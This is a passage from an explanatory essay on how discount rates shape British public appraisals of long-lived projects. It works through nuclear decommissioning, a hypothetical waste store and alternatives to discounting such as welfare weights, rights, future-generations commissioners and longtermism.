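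A higher discount rate can also hide rising costs. During 2025/26 the undiscounted cost rose by almost £50 billion, but the discounted cost rose by only £2.3 billion. Higher discount rates reduced the discounted cost by £10.1 billion, nearly cancelling an £11.0 billion increase from new cost estimates.

Delay has a similar effect. The NDA now expects to finish clearing the former Magnox power stations and related sites in 2130, twenty years later than it had assumed. The undiscounted cost of this work rose by £7 billion over the year, but the revised plans lowered the discounted estimate by £0.5 billion because they moved more of the spending further into the future. The NDA says it extended the work to fit revised assumptions about its funding.

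### Why the accounts use different rates

The Treasury sets the rates used in the NDA's accounts each year, based on the government's borrowing costs and inflation forecasts. In 2025/26 they ranged from 1.14% for the first year to 3.32% for years 11 to 40. It makes sense for these rates to follow the market, because accounts are meant to show how much the state owes on a particular date. When departments appraise whether a project makes society better off, they need a stable rate so that they can compare projects from one year to the next.

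Other parts of the British government choose rates for their own reasons. The rate for public service pensions is 1.7% above inflation, because taxes will pay for the pensions and economic growth determines how much tax the government can collect. The rate for compensating people with serious injuries is 0.5%, based on what they could expect to earn by investing the money. A loss of £10,000 a year for 50 years is worth £441,000 at 0.5% and £235,000 at 3.5%.

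Accounting rates can still influence public spending, because the government monitors departments' liabilities. One respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey said that provisions for disposing of nuclear submarines made up most of one category of the Ministry of Defence's spending. A rise in the Treasury's rate turned a large deficit in that category into a large surplus.

### Clean up now or wait?

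The best time to do the work can also depend on the discount rate. Suppose a government could dismantle a reactor now for £1 billion, or guard and maintain it for 60 years at £20 million a year and then dismantle it for £2 billion. Waiting would cost £3.2 billion before discounting. The present value of that cost is £893 million at a 3% rate, so waiting looks cheaper, but it rises to £1.3 billion at 2%, which favours dismantling the reactor now.

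If the government waits, people alive in 60 years will receive a £2 billion bill for a reactor that produced no electricity for them, and nobody has to set money aside to pay it. There are sometimes good reasons to wait, such as letting radioactivity fall enough to make the work safer. An analyst should then include the lower risk to workers as a benefit, since the discount rate doesn't account for it.

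Freeman and Groom would exclude nuclear decommissioning from the standard schedule of discount rates. They compare its effects on different generations to a project's effects on different regions. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's planned work would fall just within their 125-year limit for standard rates, since it runs until 2145, 119 years from now. A decision about where to bury the waste would exceed that limit because the waste will remain dangerous for far longer.

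### Do governments follow the results?

Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reports that when the British Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September 2026, it said the change would give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". The cut can affect what gets built only if the people who choose projects take appraisals into account, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

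*Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) compared road investments in Norway and Sweden. In Norway, neither a road's benefits nor its costs seemed to affect whether the government chose it. In Sweden, benefit-cost ratios strongly affected civil servants' decisions, especially for expensive roads, but had only a weak effect on politicians' decisions, and only for small projects. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support.

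If Norwegian decisions ignored benefits and costs, a different discount rate would have changed the appraisals but not which roads were built. In Sweden, it could have had a large effect on which projects civil servants chose. Eliasson and Lundberg similarly found that planning authorities were more likely to include projects with higher benefit-cost ratios in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. The relationship was strongest among projects with low or moderate ratios.

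A change in the rate probably matters most for projects whose benefits and costs are nearly equal. The proposed British schedule of discount rates raises the flood barrier's benefit-cost ratio from 1.04 to 1.21, which might persuade a planner to include it. Raising another project's ratio from 4.0 to 4.6 would probably make little difference, because the planner would already consider it a good investment.

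The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy (2022) reports that the relatively few studies of governments' actual choices have been discouraging, because governments rarely select the highest-ranked projects. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that its main value lies in eliminating some of the worst projects. This is plausible, and if officials drop or redesign bad projects before the final list, a study of that list will understate how much appraisal mattered. Studies could also overstate its effect, because planners might have favored the projects with high benefit-cost ratios anyway.

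These studies are mostly about transport, where many of the benefits arrive within a few decades, so they provide little evidence on whether ministers would follow an appraisal of a project whose benefits come mainly after 2100. Politicians who favour regions that vote for them have less reason to favour people who cannot vote yet, so appraisals may influence decisions about such projects less than decisions about roads.

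### When the forecasts are too optimistic

A discount rate is applied to forecast costs and benefits, and forecasts for public projects are often too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester analyzed 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries and found that planners strongly underestimated costs and overestimated benefits, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy.

Flyvbjerg has argued that honest mistakes alone cannot explain such a persistent bias. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) considers whether it comes from deception or from the way governments select projects. Selection can produce overruns even if nobody lies. Suppose ten projects would each cost £110 million and bring £100 million in benefits. Analysts estimate the cost at £90 million for five of them and £130 million for the others, so their estimates are right on average. The government builds the five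 with the low estimates, and each overruns by £20 million and loses £10 million. The other five are never built, so nobody discovers that their costs were overestimated.

The right remedy depends on the explanation. Penalties for misleading forecasts may reduce deception, but they won't remove errors that come from selection. To address those errors, analysts need to compare past estimates with what approved projects actually cost, and correct new estimates before ministers choose.

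Modest errors in estimating costs and benefits can outweigh a change in the discount rate. Moving from the old British schedule to the proposed one adds £17 million to the value of the flood barrier. If the barrier costs 15% more than expected and prevents 10% less damage, its cost rises to £115 million and its benefits under the proposed schedule fall to £109 million, so it fails on both schedules. At a 2% rate, its benefits would still exceed its cost by £29 million.

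## What can guide a decision when discounting is not enough?

A decision about where to bury nuclear waste can have its largest effects long after the period that British analysts assess. Suppose a government can build a shallow store, or spend £100 million more on a deep one that will never leak. The shallow store costs £1 million a year to monitor and has a 10% chance of leaking in 300 years. A leak would kill 1,000 people in a town of 100,000, so the expected harm is 100 deaths. British departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, which puts that harm at £200 million.

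Here is what the deep store would bring, using the discount rates proposed in the 2026 British review and continuing the last of them beyond year 125:

| When | Effect of choosing the deep store | Undiscounted | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Higher building cost | −£100m | −£100m |
| Years 1–30 | No monitoring | +£30m | +£19.6m |
| Years 31–125 | No monitoring | +£95m | +£15.1m |
| Years 126–299 | No monitoring | +£174m | +£1.9m |
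| Year 300 | 100 fewer deaths on average | +£200m | +£0.2m |
| Total | | +£399m | −£63m |

The deep store's costs exceed its benefits by £63 million. An official total would cover only the first 125 years and leave out the leak, but including the leak changes the result very little.

### Showing each generation's gains and losses

The undiscounted figures show that people today would pay £100 million for the deep store and every later generation would gain. Freeman and Groom want ministers to see these figures as well as the −£63 million, which alone might lead a minister to assume that the store is a waste of money for everyone.

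Ministers still have no rule for weighing one generation's loss against another's gain, and adding up the undiscounted figures doesn't provide a good one. If monitoring cost £1 million a year and had to continue for 10,000 years, the savings would add up to £10 billion, which would justify spending £9 billion more on the deep store today. Most of that money would be spent to spare future people the annual cost, though they may be far richer than we are.

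### Calculating well-being directly

Beyond 125 years, the reviewers would replace the standard discount rates with an explicit analysis of welfare. They quote Deborah Lucas, who thinks that present values over such periods are unreliable however the discount rate is chosen, and that "alternative decision criteria need to be established".

A welfare analysis estimates people's well-being with and without the project, and compares that instead of money. This makes a large difference to the store because economic growth no longer reduces the weight of a death in 300 years; only pure time preference, δ, does. At a δ of 0.5%, the 100 deaths count as much as 22 deaths today, or £45 million, and the deep store still fails, but only by £19 million. If δ is zero, the deaths count in full, the monitoring savings are also worth more, and the deep store passes by £146 million.

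Part of this improvement comes from correcting the fixed value of £2 million per death, which analysts could also do in an ordinary discounted total. But the decision now clearly depends on δ, and a more elaborate calculation cannot settle an ethical disagreement about its value.

The 10% chance of a leak may also be little more than a guess. Freeman and Groom mention minimax regret as a method for cases where nobody can put a meaningful probability on an outcome. The analyst works out the most each option could cost compared with the best choice in hindsight, then picks the option for which this maximum regret is smallest. With δ at 0.5%, choosing the deep store wastes £63 million if the shallow one would never have leaked. Choosing the shallow store costs £385 million if it does leak, so the rule favours the deep store.

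A rule that ignores probabilities would favour the deep store even if the chance of a leak were one in a million. This seems too cautious when geologists can at least say that a leak is very unlikely. The reviewers call such methods largely untested in practice, and warn that people sometimes describe a probability as unknowable when it is only hard to estimate.

### Extra weight for the worse off

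Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, would judge policies by a social welfare function, which is a formula for ranking outcomes according to everyone's well-being. He favours a function that gives priority to the worse off:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Here w is again lifetime well-being, and g rises more slowly as w increases. If g is the square root, for example, raising one person's lifetime well-being from 16 to 25 counts as much as raising another's from 81 to 100. This goes further than the elasticity of marginal utility, η, because it gives less weight to extra well-being, and not only to extra money, when the person already has more of it.

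Suppose that a full life today has a well-being of 64, and a death halfway through reduces it to 25. In 300 years, a full life has a well-being of 100, and the leak reduces each victim's to 49. The future victim loses 51 units and the present one loses 39, so the future death counts as about 30% worse if we simply add up well-being. If we add up the square roots of well-being instead, each death lowers the sum by 3, so the two deaths count equally.

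So if people in the future are better off, giving priority to the worse off is a reason to do less for them. Adler's approach helps future people most if they turn out to be poor, or if a policy seriously harms some of them in particular. In the second case, the result depends on whether the analyst evaluates people's prospects or how their lives turn out. Before the leak, each of the 100,000 residents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, so they all have an expected well-being of almost 100 and nobody looks badly off. Applying the square root to these prospects gives a total loss of 255, while applying it to how the lives turn out gives an expected loss of 300, because the victims are then among the worst off.

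Adler prefers to judge policies by how lives turn out. The main objection is that this can mean rejecting a gamble that everyone affected would accept. But his approach suits long-term policy because an analyst can estimate how many people a leak would kill without identifying anyone whose prospects it worsens.

Governments have made limited use of much simpler weights, such as those based on income. Freeman and Groom say that British analysts apply income-based weights inconsistently even to people alive today, and recommend using them routinely. Departments that cannot yet do this will find it hard to weigh lifetime well-being across three centuries.

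### Limits first, then costs

A government could instead decide what it will not do to future people, then use cost-benefit analysis to find the cheapest way of respecting that limit. Britain's target-based carbon values work similarly. According to HM Treasury's *Environmental discount rate review conclusion*, the government updated these values in September 2021 to reflect the net zero emissions target, which raised the estimated cost of policies that increase emissions. Freeman and Groom suggest the same method for wildlife. Officials would estimate the cost of meeting legal and international biodiversity targets and use that cost in every appraisal.

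Some rules for radioactive waste also set limits without discounting. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency set rules for a proposed store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They cap the radiation dose to someone living nearby at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, and at 100 millirem a year after that, up to a million years.

For natural resources, the limit depends on what can replace them. Hubacek and Mauerhofer distinguish weak sustainability, which requires only that natural and human-made capital together do not shrink, from strong sustainability, which requires natural capital itself to be maintained. Under an intermediate view, governments must protect "critical" natural capital, the parts that have no substitute. Suppose the leak would poison the town's groundwater. Under weak sustainability, we could make up for this by leaving enough machines, buildings and knowledge,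 but under strong sustainability we could not. Under the intermediate view, it depends on whether the town could get water from somewhere else.

Sunstein and Rowell object that protecting a particular forest or lake isn't always better for later generations than funding research or reducing public debt. Kysar replies that someone has to check whether people today are actually doing such things. This would take national accounts that include natural resources and don't count consumption as investment, and a way to make up any shortfall. Without these, a promise to replace lost nature with other wealth is hard to test. Freeman and Groom also want better records of wealth, and would extend the British system for assessing a project's effects on natural capital to other kinds of wealth, such as health and skills. Checking each project can prevent a series of small losses from adding up to a large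 one.

A limit can also hide a trade-off. Suppose a third design, a shallow store lined with clay, costs £60 million more than the basic one and reduces the chance of a leak to 0.8%. The government builds the clay store if the limit is 1%, but has to spend another £40 million on the deep one if the limit is 0.5%. The stricter limit prevents eight more deaths on average, at £5 million each, although departments normally value preventing a death at £2 million. There may be good reasons to pay more, but officials should know when they are. Limits are most useful where the loss is irreplaceable or where a price would be little more than a guess.

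### Keeping the waste within reach

When a harm is irreversible, Freeman and Groom recommend real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to change a decision later. They understand that the Dutch government has used it successfully, for example in developing Rotterdam's harbour. The current Green Book warns that the method can give a false sense of accuracy because it requires probabilities for different scenarios. Freeman and Groom reply that calculating present values under uncertainty requires probabilities too.

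Suppose the government builds the shallow store so that the waste can be removed, and that 50 years of tests will reveal whether the site is one of the 10% that leak. Moving the waste would then cost £300 million. With a 10% chance of having to move it, the expected cost is £30 million, which is worth £7.5 million today. That is much cheaper than choosing the deep store now.

But the plan works only if the government in year 50 pays to move the waste. It would have to spend £300 million to save 1,000 people who will live 250 years later. If it applied the same discount rates as in the table and still valued each death at £2 million, it would put the benefit at only £5.5 million and leave the waste where it was. Keeping the option to move the waste does little for future people if no government has a reason to use it. A law requiring the government to move the waste if the tests go badly,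 with money set aside to do so, would make the plan more credible.

### Rights and small risks

If people in 300 years have a right not to be killed by our waste, it isn't enough to show that we leave them richer. Hubacek and Mauerhofer quote the philosopher Brian Barry, who argued that doing good does not cancel out doing harm. In his example, someone who pays to straighten a road and saves two lives a year may not then shoot one motorist a year. On this view, economic growth cannot make up for deaths from a waste leak.

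*Toward a Better Understanding of Intergenerational Justice* (Bobertz, 1987) discusses the objection that people who do not exist cannot hold rights. This objection seems weak in the case of the store. The residents will exist when the leak kills them, and if they have a right to life then, our actions today can violate it. If someone buried a bomb with a 300-year timer, we would not excuse them because the victims were not yet born. Bobertz instead objects to rights because they focus too much on individuals and neglect people's concern for a community that continues over time.

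Rights are harder to apply when harm is only possible. If the right forbids any risk of death, the government cannot build either store, because the lorries carrying the waste might kill someone. It cannot leave the waste where it is either. If the right forbids only risks above 1 in 500, the shallow store is acceptable, since each resident's risk is 1 in 1,000. The government could then build one near each of 50 towns and kill 5,000 people on average without violating anyone's rights.

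The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests asking whether a risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, put one another at risk, but most gain from being able to drive. The people living above the store in 300 years will get none of the electricity whose generation produced the waste. They may still have gained from it indirectly, because cheap power helped build the economy they inherit, so Hansson's test doesn't automatically settle the matter. But it does show why a risk we impose on the town is harder to justify than an equal risk its residents choose for themselves.

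A right also needs someone to enforce it. US statutes often mention future generations, but Bobertz describes how courts look for an identifiable person who has been injured. In 1969 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued to stop Disney's plan for a ski resort in a Californian wilderness, and an appeals court held that the club had no standing to bring the case. Standing would be even harder to establish for people born in 2326, because nobody can identify them yet.

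### A representative for future people

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and to work towards seven national goals. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner to represent future people. The Commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, and a body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why in public.

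If a Welsh public body proposed the shallow store, the commissioner could ask why it had accepted a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people, but could not stop the project. The economist Emilio Padilla would give such an institution much more power. According to Hubacek and Mauerhofer, he wants it to be able to punish practices that endanger future generations' rights, arrange compensation for them, and finance the change to sustainable practices.

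The best-known test came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. A planning inspector had recommended building it. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the road's cost and environmental effects, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Act made. That year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, and described the Act's duties as deliberately vague and aspirational.

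Evaluations of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act have been mixed. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were applying the Act but needed to do so more consistently. A committee of the Welsh Parliament reported in 2021 that late and short-term funding made it harder for public bodies to plan ahead. In 2025 the Auditor General concluded that the Act was not yet bringing about the system-wide change intended. These evaluations cannot show what would have happened without the Act.

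A more basic objection to giving a commissioner more power is that future people cannot choose their representative or correct one who misunderstands what they want. The objection is weaker for preventing a leak, which nobody will want, than for choosing between preserving a landscape and building homes. Hubacek and Mauerhofer think planning processes involving many groups may work better than a single global guardian, although everyone who takes part in those processes is also alive today.

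### When the far future outweighs everything else

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in their 2021 paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are all close to the best for the far future, and most of their benefits come then. Their main reason is how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, and 10 billion people are born each century, 100 trillion people are still to be born.

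On this reasoning, the deep store may be a poor use of £100 million even though it protects people in the distant future. The store saves 100 lives on average. If people who would otherwise never be born count, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion also saves 100 lives on average. Spending the £100 million on preventing extreme pandemics would then do more good if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in a trillion.

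Nobody can tell whether a programme reduces the chance of extinction by one in a trillion or not at all, and it seems wrong to base government spending on such small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities are not so small for society as a whole, which can do much more to reduce the risk than one person can. Their calculation also depends on counting lives that might never begin. They think the case for longtermism can be made without counting these lives, because present choices may affect how well future people live, for example by determining what kind of governments they have.

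Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in a 2023 paper that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Suppose a programme reduces by 1 in 10,000 the chance that a pandemic or nuclear war kills all 70 million people in a country within the next decade. On average, it saves 7,000 lives, worth £14 billion at £2 million each. The analyst doesn't have to count anyone not yet born, and the discount rate hardly matters because the benefits come so soon.

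The argument also has a political advantage. Voters might reject a government that demanded large sacrifices for people a million years from now, but they want to avoid dying in a pandemic themselves. The estimate still depends on a risk that nobody can measure well. If the programme reduces the chance by only 1 in 100,000, it is worth £1.4 billion, which is a reason to begin with the cheapest and best-supported measures.

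The argument doesn't apply to the town above the waste store, because everyone the leak would kill will be born centuries from now. For policies that benefit only later generations, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend what present people are willing to pay out of concern for the future. Building the deep store would cost about £1.43 extra for each of 70 million people. A government could ask them whether they would pay that much to remove a one-in-ten chance that a leak kills 1,000 people in 300 years.
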